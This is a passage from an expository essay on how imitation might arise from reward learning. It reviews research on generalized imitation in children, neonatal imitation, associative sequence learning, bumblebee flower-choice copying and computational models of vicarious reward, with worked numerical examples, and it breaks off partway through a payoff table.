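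That concession matters more than it may seem to, because an animal of the kind that Lind and colleagues simulate would have to learn the forty-first gesture from scratch, like the forty before it. To copy that gesture without being trained on it, the child has to detect what it has in common with the other forty. The gestures look different and use different muscles, but in each case her movement was the *same as* the trainer's. Reward can strengthen a response to that relation only if the learner can detect it. This is the correspondence problem again, and the training studies show that these children could solve it, at least within one kind of act, by the end of training.

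Another difficulty is that children often copy something hours or days later, when the model has gone. In Lind and colleagues' simulations, an animal that has learned to respond to the sight of another does so only when the other is there. Miller and Dollard's partial answer was that someone who has practised an act with a model can learn to connect it to other cues in the surroundings and then perform it alone. This does not explain an act that the observer performs for the first time after the delay. A behaviour analyst could add that adults reward delayed copying too, as when a parent asks a child to show her grandmother the dance she saw yesterday. That might well explain why the child is willing to do it, but she must also have stored what she saw, and Bandura's four processes were meant to explain how people do that.

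*Psychological Explanations of Observational Learning*, a chapter of Texas Wesleyan's online textbook, adds the objection that people do not copy everything they see, but choose particular models and behaviours. This objection seems weak, because a learner that copies for reward should be selective when only some models are worth copying. Miller and Dollard trained children to discriminate between leaders for this reason.

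### Why copy when nobody rewards it?

Bandura's remaining objection was that people copy even when neither they nor the model is rewarded. In his 1965 experiment, children who saw the model face no consequences still copied the model's behaviour. The usual reply is that these children had been rewarded for imitating before, and that behaviour rewarded only some of the time is slow to disappear.

Behaviour analysts have also suggested that children fail to tell rewarded imitations from unrewarded ones. The update rule from the first section shows how this would work in the experiment with ten-month-olds. Suppose praise is worth 1, an infant copies all 15 actions equally often, and she keeps a single value for "do what mother does". Ten of the 15 actions earn praise when she copies them, so the value settles around 10/15, or 0.67, and she has the same reason to copy all of them. If she kept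 a separate value for each action, ten values would approach 1 and the other five would approach 0. A single value also explains why rewarded and unrewarded imitations rise and fall together.

Steinman (1970), in *The social control of generalized imitation*, found evidence against this explanation. The children he tested copied both rewarded and unrewarded acts. When the experimenter told them not to copy the unrewarded acts, they stopped at once, so they already knew which acts were rewarded. They had apparently copied the others because an adult had shown them an act and seemed to expect them to copy it. In another experiment, several changes in the rewards affected unrewarded imitation in only one of three children, whereas the experimenter's presence or absence affected it in all three.

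These findings can fit a reward account. Adults often reward children for doing as they are told, so a child who sees an adult present and demonstrating something has good reason to expect that compliance will be rewarded. But on this account, the children had learned to do what adults seem to want, and they imitated because that was what these adults wanted. Such a habit would not lead a child to copy another child who wanted nothing from her.

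The children in these sessions gave up almost nothing by copying an unrewarded act, because they had nothing better to do. In a study that used coloured lights as signals, experimenters rewarded imitation under one light and pressing a button under another. The children did whichever was rewarded, and they switched when the experimenters swapped the lights. Like a payoff maximiser, they did not copy when copying meant giving up a reward. The unrewarded imitation in the other studies is no evidence against the children being payoff maximisers, because a learner that loses nothing by copying has no reason to stop.

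### Who arranged the rewards

Rewarding matching can clearly create a habit of matching that extends beyond the rewarded acts. The 1967 study is the best evidence, since those children did not imitate beforehand, and the habit strengthened when matching earned food and weakened when it did not. In all of these experiments, however, the experimenters deliberately arranged for matching to be rewarded.

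Miller and Dollard trained the leader rat to go to the right place in the maze, and gave the follower food for going there too. The food did not depend on anyone judging how alike the two rats were, so a follower that found the right arm on its own would have eaten just as well. Baer and his colleagues, by contrast, gave children food *for* resembling the trainer. Standing up has no natural connection with food, and a child who stood up at the wrong moment got nothing. That is a separate reward for resembling others, which payoff maximisation excludes. The rat experiment therefore comes closer to testing whether a learner can discover copying from its own payoffs, although the rats learned only which way to turn. The children learned something much more like imitation, but from a teacher who rewarded them for it.

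Gewirtz and Stingle could reply that parents reward copying too. They smile when a baby waves back and praise a toddler who repeats a word, and Cigales argues that such rewards are easy to miss because they are spread over a long time. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since one can always suppose that a child who imitates had the necessary rewards at some point. The training studies show that such rewards are enough for some children, but not whether most children learn to imitate this way. The three children in the 1967 study had lived among adults for years without starting to imitate. Perhaps nobody had rewarded them consistently enough, or perhaps they lacked something that lets other children imitate without a trainer physically guiding them.

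## Where does the ability to match another's action come from?

When a father purses his lips at his baby daughter, she can see his mouth but only feel her own, so she can't tell by looking which muscles to tighten. Matching a seen action to one's own movements is called the correspondence problem, and it is hardest in cases like this. It is easier with hands, because a child can watch her own hand close and compare it with her father's. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007), in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, call actions like closing a hand perceptually transparent and facial expressions perceptually opaque.

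Even if copying has always earned the girl a smile, and she is eager to purse her lips too, she still has to find the right movement. She could pull faces at random until someone rewarded one of them, but then someone else would have to judge the match, as the trainers did in the 1967 study of children who did not imitate. An account based on payoffs alone therefore has to explain how a child can match an action, as well as why she would want to.

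### Do newborns imitate?

The psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and M. Keith Moore argued that people are born able to match other people's actions. In 1977 they reported that infants in their first weeks copied adults' facial gestures. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of the experiments, with infants aged 12 to 17 days. An adult kept a neutral face for 90 seconds, then either stuck out the tongue, opened the mouth or pushed out the lips, repeating the same gesture four times in 15 seconds. The infant had 20 seconds to respond. Six students who did not know which gesture the infant had seen watched the videos and ranked the gestures by how likely the infant was to be imitating each one.

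According to *Influence of Action-Effect Associations Acquired by Ideomotor Learning on Imitation*, Meltzoff and Moore's explanation, active intermodal mapping, is that the infant compares the act she sees with the feeling of her own body. She can compare them because she represents both as relations between body parts, such as a tongue beyond the lips. If her tongue is not yet where the adult's is, she can correct it. This would give her a general solution to the correspondence problem without a built-in wish to copy. When she uses it could still depend on rewards.

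Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, ran a much more demanding test. They recruited 106 infants and tested them at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. At each visit, an infant saw eleven displays for a minute each: four facial gestures, two hand gestures, three vocal sounds, and two moving objects that resembled a tongue and a mouth. An infant who imitates should produce a gesture more often when she sees it than when she sees the other ten displays.

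None of the nine human gestures passed the test for imitation. Infants stuck out their tongues more at a protruding tongue than at seven of the other displays, but not reliably more than at an opening mouth, a happy face or a sad face. The choice of comparison could make infants appear to imitate. When the researchers compared tongue protrusion only with mouth opening, as many earlier studies had, they found imitation at one week and at nine weeks, but when they used the happy face instead, they found no effect at any age.

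Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018) replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* with a list of eleven flaws in the design. They argued that eleven demonstrations in a row would tire a newborn, and that some of the infants were drowsy. Newborns also cannot produce an "ee" sound, so they could not have imitated one. Each infant saw a gesture in action for at most 30 seconds. In an earlier review of 23 studies, every study that showed the gesture for at least 60 seconds found imitation, compared with 31 per cent of those that showed it for 40 seconds or less.

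They then reanalysed the data, comparing the number of tongue protrusions in response to a protruding tongue with the average for the ten other displays. The difference was significant at all four ages, though fairly small (between 0.24 and 0.40 standard deviations). They also objected to requiring a significant difference from every control separately. Even if the effect is real, a study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it in each comparison would, on average, miss it in about two out of ten.

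That objection to the standard of proof is fair, but the three comparisons that failed in the combined data all involved silent, moving faces, which does not look like chance. An infant who sticks out her tongue at lively faces in general would also score above an average that includes her responses to boxes, tubes and hands. The psychologist Susan Jones has long argued that tongue protrusion is a response to anything interesting. However, Oostenbroek and colleagues acknowledge that infants stuck out their tongues less often at faces making sounds, which counts against this reading.

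In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 papers. The average effect was sizeable, at 0.68 standard deviations, but the studies disagreed widely. The disagreement was explained by which research group ran the study, as six groups consistently found imitation while others consistently did not. None of the thirteen differences in method that earlier reviewers had blamed, including the length of the demonstration and the number of gestures, explained it. Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, as would be expected if small studies that found nothing stayed unpublished.

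Davis and colleagues give two possible explanations. Some laboratories may be doing something right that nobody has identified, or newborns may not imitate and the positive results may come from the freedom researchers have in collecting and analysing such data. One of their examples, *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (Nagy, Pilling and colleagues, 2019), had no fixed rule for when to stop demonstrating, so an experimenter could unknowingly carry on until the baby happened to match. All seven people who wrote the meta-analysis had worked on the 2016 study, and that study's critics included Meltzoff, so neither side was neutral.

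Any inborn ability to match is therefore weak or hard to elicit in the first weeks, and the best evidence for it concerns a single gesture. Active intermodal mapping would lead us to expect much more. But this doesn't show that children learn to match, because the ability could mature after birth without being learned, just as teeth grow in.

### Matching as a learned association

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children learn to match others' actions through what she calls associative sequence learning. According to *Learning to understand others' actions*, the brain cells that respond to the sight of an action at first have only weak, haphazard connections to the cells that produce actions. When someone repeatedly sees an action while performing it, the connection between that sight and that movement grows stronger, until the sight alone activates the movement.

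A learner can link seeing an action with doing it only if the two occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose a mother smiles 60 per cent of the time when her baby is smiling and 10 per cent of the time when he is not. His own smile then predicts the sight of a smile, and he can learn the link. If she smiled all day, he would see a smile every time he smiled but would have no reason to connect the two.

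A baby gets this experience for hand movements by watching his own hands, but for facial movements he needs help, such as a mirror or an adult who imitates him. Catmur and colleagues point out that people also react alike to the same event. A spectator who groans at a missed goal, for example, sees other people's faces fall at the same moment. An adult who demonstrates an act and then physically guides a child through it, as the trainers did in 1967, also pairs the sight with the movement. On Heyes's account, that guidance could have built the link, while the food gave the children a reason to use it.

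The baby can learn this without a reward. He needs a general ability to associate things that occur together, and surroundings in which he sees movements like his own as he makes them. A child who grew up without mirrors or company could not learn to match a smile this way, however large the reward for matching would have been. So Heyes explains matching without an inborn matching ability, but she does not derive it from payoffs. The information about which movements match comes largely from other people, many of whom can already imitate.

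Once seeing an act is linked to performing it, rewards can teach an animal when to perform it. Lind and colleagues describe a simulated animal that already has such a link. It sees another animal perform the act in a new situation, performs it too, and receives food. It thereby learns to perform the act in that situation sooner than it would have by trial and error. To explain how new skills are copied, Heyes proposes that an observer learns the order of their parts by watching, while existing links supply the movement for each part. This would let a child copy an unfamiliar dance made of familiar steps, but not a step unlike anything she had both seen and done.

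*What's Special about Human Imitation?* objects that if the same general learning process underlies all kinds of imitation, success in one kind should bring success in others, and it does not. But even if the learning process is general, the links it forms are specific, so someone with years of practice at matching hand movements could still be poor at matching faces. Heyes's account faces a more serious problem if a child can match an opaque movement for which she has never had paired experience.

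### Training people to mismatch

If experience forms the links, different experience should be able to change them. Catmur and colleagues tested this by training adults to move one finger whenever they saw a different one move. They measured the effect with magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls movement. Each pulse makes the hand muscles twitch, and a bigger twitch means the muscle was more ready to move. Before training, the muscle that moves the little finger twitched more when people watched a little finger move than when they watched an index finger move, and the muscle that moves the index finger twitched more when they watched an index finger move.

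The researchers screened 44 people, kept the 16 with the clearest effect and divided them randomly into two groups. One group moved the same finger as the hand on the screen. The other moved the index finger on seeing the little finger move, and vice versa. A day after 864 training trials, the pattern had not changed in the matching group but had reversed in the mismatching group, whose little-finger muscle now twitched more at the sight of a moving index finger than at the sight of a moving little finger.

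Both groups had seen and made each movement equally often, so the difference must have come from how seeing and doing were paired. Choosing the people who showed the clearest effect probably exaggerated its initial size, but that should make the effect shrink in both groups on a second test, not reverse in one. *fMRI Evidence of 'Mirror' Responses to Geometric Shapes* reports that after people had practised making a particular hand movement whenever they saw a particular shape, brain scans showed responses to the shapes of the kind normally associated with seeing actions. The learned link evidently does not require the sight to resemble the movement.

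These experiments show that experience can change the links in adults, but not how the links first formed. Blinking, for example, is unlearned, yet people can learn to suppress it. The experiments also used fingers and hands, which people have watched all their lives, so they provide little evidence about faces.

A more recent experiment suggests that some of the matching is hard to retrain. In *Does experience modulate automatic imitation?*, Genovese, Fanghella and colleagues (2026) asked 80 adults to open or close a hand in response to a coloured cue. They were to ignore a hand on the screen that also opened or closed. People respond faster when the two movements match, an effect called automatic imitation. Half of the participants then practised doing the opposite of what they saw for 720 trials. When the cue came 200 milliseconds after the on-screen hand moved, the practice cut this advantage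 from 47 milliseconds to 23. When the cue and the movement came at the same time, the advantage barely changed, from 23 milliseconds to 21.

Genovese and colleagues argue that training should have weakened a single set of learned links at every delay. They suggest that a fast, rigid process produces the imitation and a slower, flexible one can counteract it. They accept that longer training might change the fast process too. Even if the fast process is rigid in adults, it need not be inborn, because someone who has seen her own hand close every time she closed it for 25 years has had far more practice at matching than 720 trials can undo.

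Infants are better subjects for studying where the ability to match actions comes from, because they have little experience and experimenters can add to it. In *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026) gave some four-month-olds a toy with a mirror and others the same toy with the mirror covered. Over two weeks, the mirror group spent about 18 minutes a day looking at their reflections and the control group under 7. Afterwards, the mirror group showed more activity over a brain area involved in moving the face when they watched videos of other infants' expressions. But electrodes on their cheeks and brows detected no increase in mimicry.

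The brain result fits Heyes's account, although 34 of the 52 infants in that analysis had no usable recording from before the training. The mimicry result is hard to interpret because neither group reliably mimicked at either test. Richmond and colleagues suggest that the infants may have learned to connect seeing a face with moving their own, without connecting a particular expression with the movement that produces it. That general connection would not solve the correspondence problem. In earlier studies, infants whose mothers imitated them more also showed more facial mimicry or more of this brain activity, but family sociability might explain both the mothers' imitation and the infants' responses.

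### Copying a choice without matching a movement

A bumblebee that follows another to a green flower already knows how to fly to a flower and needs only a reason to pick this one. Copying a choice therefore avoids the correspondence problem, because the bee does not have to work out how the other bee moved its wings. There is good evidence that ordinary learning can produce this kind of copying in bumblebees.

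The biologists Ellouise Leadbeater and Lars Chittka found that, among flowers of the same colour, bumblebees prefer to land where another bee already is. The bees might have learned that occupied flowers tend to hold nectar, or they might simply be drawn to other bees. Other experiments separate copying from the presence of other bees. *Bumblebee social learning outcomes correlate with their flower-facing behaviour* describes the usual procedure, in which an observer sits in a transparent chamber and watches live or artificial bees on coloured flowers. Observers later choose the colour they saw the others visit. Avarguès-Weber and Chittka (2014) point out in *Observational Conditioning in Flower Choice Copying by Bumblebees (Bombus terrestris)* that the observer gets no reward while watching and has no other bee to follow when it chooses.

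In 2013 Dawson and colleagues showed that whether a bee copies others depends on what it has learned to associate with them. Bees that had learned to associate other bees with sugar copied the flower choices they watched, while those that had learned to associate them with bitter quinine avoided the flowers the other bees had chosen. A built-in tendency to copy, or to approach other bees, would have led both groups to the same flowers.

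The explanation is second-order conditioning, in which an animal comes to value one thing because it appears with another that the animal has already learned to value. It takes two associations, as Scientific American's *Does Social Learning Need to be Social?* explains:

1. The observer finds sugar where there are other bees, so the sight of a bee comes to predict sugar.
2. From behind the screen it sees bees on green flowers. It tastes nothing, but green now appears together with something that predicts sugar, so green gains value as well.

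The observer later goes to the green flowers when it is alone with green and orange ones. If the presence of bees had predicted quinine, green would have gained a negative value in the same way.

The update rule for learning from rewards can describe the second step if the learned value of a bee replaces the reward. If a bee is worth 5 to the observer, green starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.2, then three sightings of a bee on a green flower raise the value of green to 1, then 1.8, then 2.44. If a bee is worth −5, green falls to −2.44 after three sightings. The observer tastes no sugar while watching, so the value of a bee should also decline if the observer watches for long enough.

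Watching another bee here changes the value of a colour, not the value of a response, so the observer can learn about green without going near it. It does not need to see the other bee drink, and in principle anything else that had reliably marked sugar could have taught it the same thing. The copying is therefore learned from the observer's own rewards, not through vicarious reinforcement.

Bees can also learn which other bees are worth watching. In *Foraging Bumblebees Selectively Attend to Other Types of Bees*, researchers placed dummy bees marked with blue or yellow paint beside flowers that held either sugar or quinine. When the observer bees later met live bees with the same markings in a new setting, they attended to those whose color had predicted sugar. Heyes similarly claims that people learn whom to copy.

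Dawson's bees come closer than Baer's children to discovering copying through their own payoffs. The experimenters arranged for the presence of other bees to predict sugar, but did not reward the observers for resembling anyone. A wild bee can learn the same association because nectar attracts other bees too. An observer still has to notice other bees and tell colours apart, but it needs both abilities to forage anyway.

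Giurfa (2012), in *Social Learning in Insects*, argues that the critical question is how insects achieve such feats. Two associations are enough to explain flower choices, but they would not teach an observer to purse its lips, because making a colour more valuable does not specify a movement. It is harder to explain how bumblebees learn to open a puzzle box in two steps, with food only after the second. Bees did not learn this on their own, and researchers could train the first demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step too. Yet a third of the bees that watched a demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward. They may have learned which parts of the box to push, and in what order, without copying how the demonstrator moved its body.

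## Does another's reward act as a reward for the observer?

A bumblebee that keeps finding sugar where there are other bees comes to value the sight of a bee. People might come to value the sight of someone else's reward in the same way, because it has often come before a reward of their own. Seeing another person's reward could also change what they do by showing them where to find rewards, or by pleasing them. Bandura allowed for both information and emotion.

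All of these readings predict that a child who overhears a teacher praising a classmate's colouring will start to colour. Their predictions differ when another person's gain means a loss for the observer. Suppose a fairground machine costs a coin to play and holds a single prize, and Julia watches Anne win it. Whoever plays next will lose a coin because the prize is gone.

If Anne's win is only information to Julia, and Julia understands how the machine works, she will keep her coin until someone tells her that the owner has put in another prize. If the win pleases Julia as her own would, she will be tempted to play even though she expects to lose. The temptation should depend on how much she likes Anne, and if she dislikes Anne, she may prefer to see her lose.

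If Julia's response to other people's wins is learned, it depends on her past. If her friends' wins usually came before her own, she will want to play at first, and will lose a few coins before the attraction fades. If she grew up competing for single prizes, she will have learned to dislike seeing others win. Either way, explaining the machine to her would not change her feelings at once.

### Three rules for learning from others

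Researchers have turned such ideas into rules they can test against people's choices. Let $Q(a)$ be the value the observer gives to option $a$.

One rule treats the other person's outcome much like the observer's own. *Developmental Changes in Learning* defines the observational prediction error as the reward the other person received minus the reward the observer expected. The observer corrects the option's value by a fraction $\alpha_o$ of that gap:

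$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha_o\,[r_{\text{other}} - Q(a)]$$

Value shaping ignores the other person's outcome. In this rule, which Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, tested on people, the option gains value just because someone else chose it, as if the choice were a reward of 1:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha_i\,[1 - Q(a)]$$

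Decision biasing leaves values alone and raises the probability $P(a)$ that the observer makes the same choice next time:

$$P(a) \leftarrow P(a) + \kappa\,[1 - P(a)]$$

Suppose Anne and Julia each have a left and a right button, and each press wins or loses a point. Before any tilt, Julia's chance of pressing left is $1/(1+e^{-5[Q(\text{left})-Q(\text{right})]})$. She values both buttons at 0, so she is equally likely to press either. $\alpha_o$, $\alpha_i$ and $\kappa$ are all 0.2. Anne presses left once.

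| Julia's rule | Value of left if Anne won | Value of left if Anne lost | Chance of left next if Anne won | Chance of left next if Anne lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational prediction error | 0.2 | −0.2 | 73% | 27% |
| Value shaping | 0.2 | 0.2 | 73% | 73% |
| Decision biasing | 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

Only the observational prediction error uses Anne's result. The effect of watching Anne lasts longer with value shaping than with decision biasing. Suppose Julia now presses left herself, loses a point, and learns from this at a rate of 0.2. With value shaping, her value for left falls from 0.2 to −0.04, and she still presses it 45 per cent of the time. With decision biasing, it falls from 0 to −0.2, and she presses it 27 per cent of the time, the same as if she had never watched Anne.

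None of the formulas explains *why* the observation counts. The first rule could include Anne's point because it is evidence of what Julia would win or because it pleases Julia. Without adjustment, that rule would lead Julia to choose the empty fairground machine.

### Learning from a win without enjoying it

In *Neural mechanisms of observational learning*, Burke, Tobler and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of 21 people as they chose between two abstract pictures. One picture gave a good result 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Before each choice, participants watched another player face the same pair. Depending on the pair, they saw nothing useful, only the player's choice, or both the choice and its result. The participants had met this player in the waiting room, but a computer made the player's choices.

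Participants chose the better picture more often when they saw the other player's choices, and more often still when they also saw the results. But they copied the player less when they saw the results, making the same choice on 41 per cent of trials, compared with 66 per cent when they saw only choices. The results therefore helped participants judge the pictures rather than simply making them copy more.

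To explain learning from choices alone, Burke used the decision-biasing rule, in which a surprising choice has a larger effect than an expected one. Activity in an upper, outer part of the frontal lobe varied with the size of this surprise. When participants saw results, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a lower part near the midline, varied with the observational prediction error.

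The ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, responded differently. Its activity rose when participants won more than expected, as it usually does. But it fell when the other player won more than expected, and rose when that player did worse than expected. If the other player's reward had acted as a reward in this region, the response should have been the reverse. Participants still learned from the other player's wins which picture was better. This is good evidence that people can learn from someone else's reward without finding it rewarding.

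Burke and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the player as a rival, although the player's winnings cost them nothing. They urge caution because the experiment had no comparison in which participants learned from something other than a person. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, describe the evidence on the striatum as mixed. Some studies link the striatum to observational prediction errors, but a meta-analysis did not. It found that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responds to prediction errors about other people's rewards as well as one's own.

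*Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* adds evidence that this region is needed for such learning, not merely active during it. Even if the same region processes both kinds of reward, that would not show that they feel alike, because the region could be estimating the pictures' value from any available evidence. *Observational reinforcement learning in children and young adults* found the signal in other frontal areas, and it was stronger in adults than in children. This age difference could reflect learning, but it could equally reflect the slow growth of the frontal lobe.

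People may still feel real pleasure at another's reward. *The anatomy of empathy*, a review of research on vicarious experience, describes an experiment that Mobbs and colleagues published in 2009. Participants watched videos of two game-show contestants, one who gave likeable answers to social and political questions and one who gave objectionable answers. They then lay in a scanner and watched both contestants play a card-guessing game. The ventral striatum's response to a contestant's success depended on how similar the participant felt to that contestant.

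In another gambling task, 31 adults won or lost money for themselves, a best friend or someone they disliked. The striatum was more active after gains than after losses for themselves and the friend, but more active after losses for the disliked person. *Neural correlates of vicarious reward processing and peer victimization experiences* likewise found that, in late childhood, the striatum's response to winning and losing depended on whether children saw the outcome go to themselves, a peer who had included them or a peer who had excluded them.

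We would expect this dependence on liking if observers felt pleasure at the wins. But a striatal response is only indirect evidence of pleasure. Participants in the 2009 experiment also had nothing to learn from the contestants' wins, so the pleasure, if that is what it was, did not have to change anyone's choices. We also can't tell from the scans whether pleasure at a friend's win is inborn. We could have learned it, because a friend's good fortune often brings us a treat too.

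### Another's choice as a substitute reward

Najar and colleagues hid the other person's outcomes to study choices alone. Pairs of participants came to the laboratory together and chose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which won a point more often than the other. The better symbol won 70 per cent of the time in the first experiment, with 24 people, and 60 per cent in the second, with 44. Between their own choices, participants saw choices that they believed were their partner's but that again came from a computer. A skilled partner chose the better symbol 80 per cent of the time and an unskilled one 20 per cent.

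The researchers compared value shaping and decision biasing with two alternatives, a learner that ignores the partner and one that works out the partner's preferences and then leans towards them. When the partner was skilled, value shaping best described an estimated 90 per cent of participants in the first experiment and all of them in the second. Decision biasing also predicts that people will copy more on their first choice after a demonstration than on their second, but the data did not show this drop. In a third data set, from 302 people who watched recorded choices of real players, value shaping again fitted best overall, though it was the best description of only about half of the participants.

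Participants gave less weight to a partner's choices than to their own outcomes, even when the partner chose better than they did. This may not be a bias, because they never found out whether the partner had won.

The unskilled partner is a test similar to the fairground machine. With only two symbols, a partner who is wrong 80 per cent of the time is as useful as one who is right 80 per cent of the time, because the observer can do the opposite. People would have copied him if his choice simply acted as a reward, and avoided what he chose if they had used his choices perfectly. In the first experiment, they mostly ignored him. In the second, a learning model that ignores the partner also fitted best until the researchers allowed the bonus for his choice to be negative. Value shaping then fitted better, which suggests that some participants had learned to avoid his choices.

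Participants had to select the partner's symbol themselves before the game continued, and selecting it might have given it value. This cannot fully explain the results, because participants with an unskilled partner also had to select his symbols but did not come to favour them.

A more serious problem is that the experimenters had told participants that each symbol was worth the same to both players, so a skilled partner's choice was evidence about which symbol led to money. Rigoli argues that participants may have concluded that the symbol led to money without coming to value it for itself. If so, "pseudo-reward" correctly describes the arithmetic, but participants were making an ordinary inference from evidence.

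The newer paper *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* tries to separate these possibilities by comparing a learner that finds agreement with others rewarding with one that finds only money rewarding but still tries to copy them. Both should repeat a choice that others made even after losing money on it. But only the first should come to prefer other things, such as pictures, that are present when it sides with the majority, just as it would prefer things that accompany money. This is a better test than counting copied choices, because evidence about which option pays gives no reason to like an irrelevant picture.

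*Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation* examines whether people who see others cheat adopt the others' preferences, or keep their own and place a biased value on the options they face. The results favour biased valuation.

Najar and colleagues also proposed a way for people to adjust how much they copy without seeing the partner's outcomes. The size of the bonus, $\alpha_i$, starts at zero, rises when the partner picks the symbol that the observer already values more, and falls when he picks the other one. With an adjustment rate of 0.2, three successive agreements would raise it to 0.2, 0.36 and then 0.49. This adjustable bonus fitted the first two experiments better than a fixed one did. The observer's own rewards therefore determine how much she copies, but the rule that turns agreement into trust is built in. *Feature-based reward learning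 shapes human social learning strategies* reports that a learner that discovers from its rewards whom to copy explains people's choices better than value shaping does.

### Passing on knowledge without reading minds

When a learner chooses between two symbols, a single choice determines the outcome, so a bonus to an option's value has the same effect as a lasting increase in the chance of choosing it. The difference matters when a learner must take many steps to reach a reward. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated such a case in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, using learners that did not infer what the expert wanted or believed.

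The learner moved around a 10-by-10 grid with walls and four possible reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. It lost a point for each step without a reward, and an attempt ended at a reward or after 40 steps. The learner shared the grid for its first ten attempts with an expert that had already practised there 120 times, then was alone for the next ten.

A value-shaping learner added a fixed bonus to whatever move it saw the expert make from a given square. A decision-biasing learner mixed its own preferred moves with moves that brought it closer to the expert. The researchers tested each rule in a model-free learner and a model-based one, which rehearsed moves on its map of the grid between steps. For comparison, they ran both learners without an expert.

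While the expert was present, every learner that used it collected more reward than the best solitary learner. The value shapers did as well as the expert and continued to do so after it left. The model-free decision biaser's performance dropped sharply as soon as it was alone, and it did worse than a model-free learner that had never had an expert, because it had followed the expert along a few routes and learned little about the rest of the grid. The model-based decision biaser had also followed the expert, but it could replan using its map, and it ended up ahead of the value shapers.

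The model-based learners that had watched the expert also learned a model of the grid closer to the expert's than a solitary learner did. Copying took them to useful places, where they learned from their own experience how the grid worked. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, the value shapers did worse at first because their bonuses now favored the wrong places, but the model-based learners recovered.

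So a learner can gain a lot from an expert without understanding it. But Keßler and colleagues wrote both copying rules into the program, so their simulations do not show that a learner would discover copying. They also tuned the strength of copying by searching for the settings that earned the most over 1,000 simulations, which is closer to evolution than to an individual learning in ten attempts. When they included the learning rates in the search, the resulting rates were so low that learners relied on the expert and did badly without it. They therefore fixed the rates at values that suited solitary learners.

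### Where the value could come from

If another's choice or reward can be valuable to an observer, something must have given it that value. Rigoli thinks that most vicarious reinforcement teaches observers only how to get what they already want, but also describes two ways people might come to want new things.

Conditioned reinforcement requires only the learner's own rewards. A neutral stimulus that repeatedly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. A 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues showed that rats can value such a stimulus for itself, ruling out the usual possibility that they value it only because it still predicts a reward they want. The rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water, and the researchers then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue.

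The same could happen with the sight of another's reward. If a girl regularly gets a treat after her brother gets one, she may come to enjoy seeing him get his. In a related 1976 experiment by Arenson, children who had watched other children receive a visual cue followed by a reward later worked for the cue alone. Rigoli notes that nobody has repeated the test with the reward made unattractive, so those children may still have been hoping for the reward.

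Rigoli's other process, imitative incentive learning, needs no such pairing. An observer works out what someone else is pursuing and starts to want it too. Rigoli finds the evidence for this thin. In a 2004 study by Aarts and colleagues, reading about a person trying to earn money made participants pursue money more, but only if they already cared about money. In a 2015 study by Garvert and colleagues, after participants made choices for a partner, their own willingness to wait for a larger sum moved towards the partner's. However, they had learned the partner's preferences from feedback on their choices, and that feedback could itself have acted as reward and punishment.

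The best case comes from Greer and Singer-Dudek's 2008 work with children aged three to five. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for correct answers did not improve their performance. They then saw other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to earn them. After that, the discs did improve their performance. *Cultural Incentive Learning* interprets this as the children adopting the others' goal. Rigoli agrees, and adds that the children had never seen the discs lead to anything else they wanted. They might still have suspected that the discs were good for something, since adults handed them out. Children of that age have also had plenty of chances to learn that what other children get is usually worth having.

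These two processes have different consequences for whether copying can come from payoffs alone. If people or other learners are born wanting what others want or enjoying others' wins, or if an engineer programs a bonus for matching an expert, copying follows from what was built in. Lind and colleagues point out a less direct route, in which the company of others is itself rewarding and so strengthens whatever behaviour leads to it.

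Conditioned reinforcement doesn't need this head start. To see how it could produce copying, multiply Anne's outcome by a weight $w$ before Julia learns from it:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha_o\,[w\,r_{\text{other}} - Q(a)]$$

Let $w$ start at 0. Each time Julia does what has just won Anne a point, she moves $w$ a fifth of the way towards her own result. This rule doesn't favour copying over doing the opposite. If she wins a point each time, $w$ rises to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49, and she begins to prefer choices that have just won Anne a point. If every machine holds a single prize and she loses a point each time, $w$ falls to −0.2, −0.36 and −0.49, and she learns to avoid machines where Anne has just won.

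A value acquired in this way can outlast the payoffs that created it. In Parkinson's study, rats kept working for a cue that no longer signalled anything they wanted, and Julia might keep copying for some time after it stopped bringing her rewards. Rigoli reports that such values fade when the reward repeatedly fails to follow, at least in the setting where the reward is missing.

It is harder for Julia to start learning to copy. While $w$ is 0, Anne's wins give Julia no reason to copy her, and $w$ can change only when Julia happens to do the same thing anyway. With two buttons that will happen about half the time, but with a hundred possible actions it will be rare, and Julia may settle on a tolerably rewarding one before she has any chance to learn that Anne was worth watching.

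## When does copying pay, and does a simple reward learner discover it?

Julia can learn from her own rewards to copy Anne only if copying Anne increases those rewards, and often it does not. Copying helps when someone else's behaviour reveals something the observer cannot see. If Julia and Anne can both see the road from the bus stop, Julia gains nothing by watching Anne, because she can get up when she sees the bus herself.

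### What watching is worth

Suppose Julia cannot see the road, and there is a one in ten chance at any moment that her bus is arriving. Getting up is worth 10 if the bus is there and −2 if it isn't, and staying seated is worth 0. Anne, who can see the road, always gets up for the bus. When there is no bus, she gets up a tenth of the time to stretch her legs. Each entry below is Julia's payoff multiplied by the chance of that situation, so the entries in a row add up to her average payoff from always doing the same thing.

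| | Anne gets up | Anne stays seated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia gets up | 0.82 | −1.62 | −0.80 |
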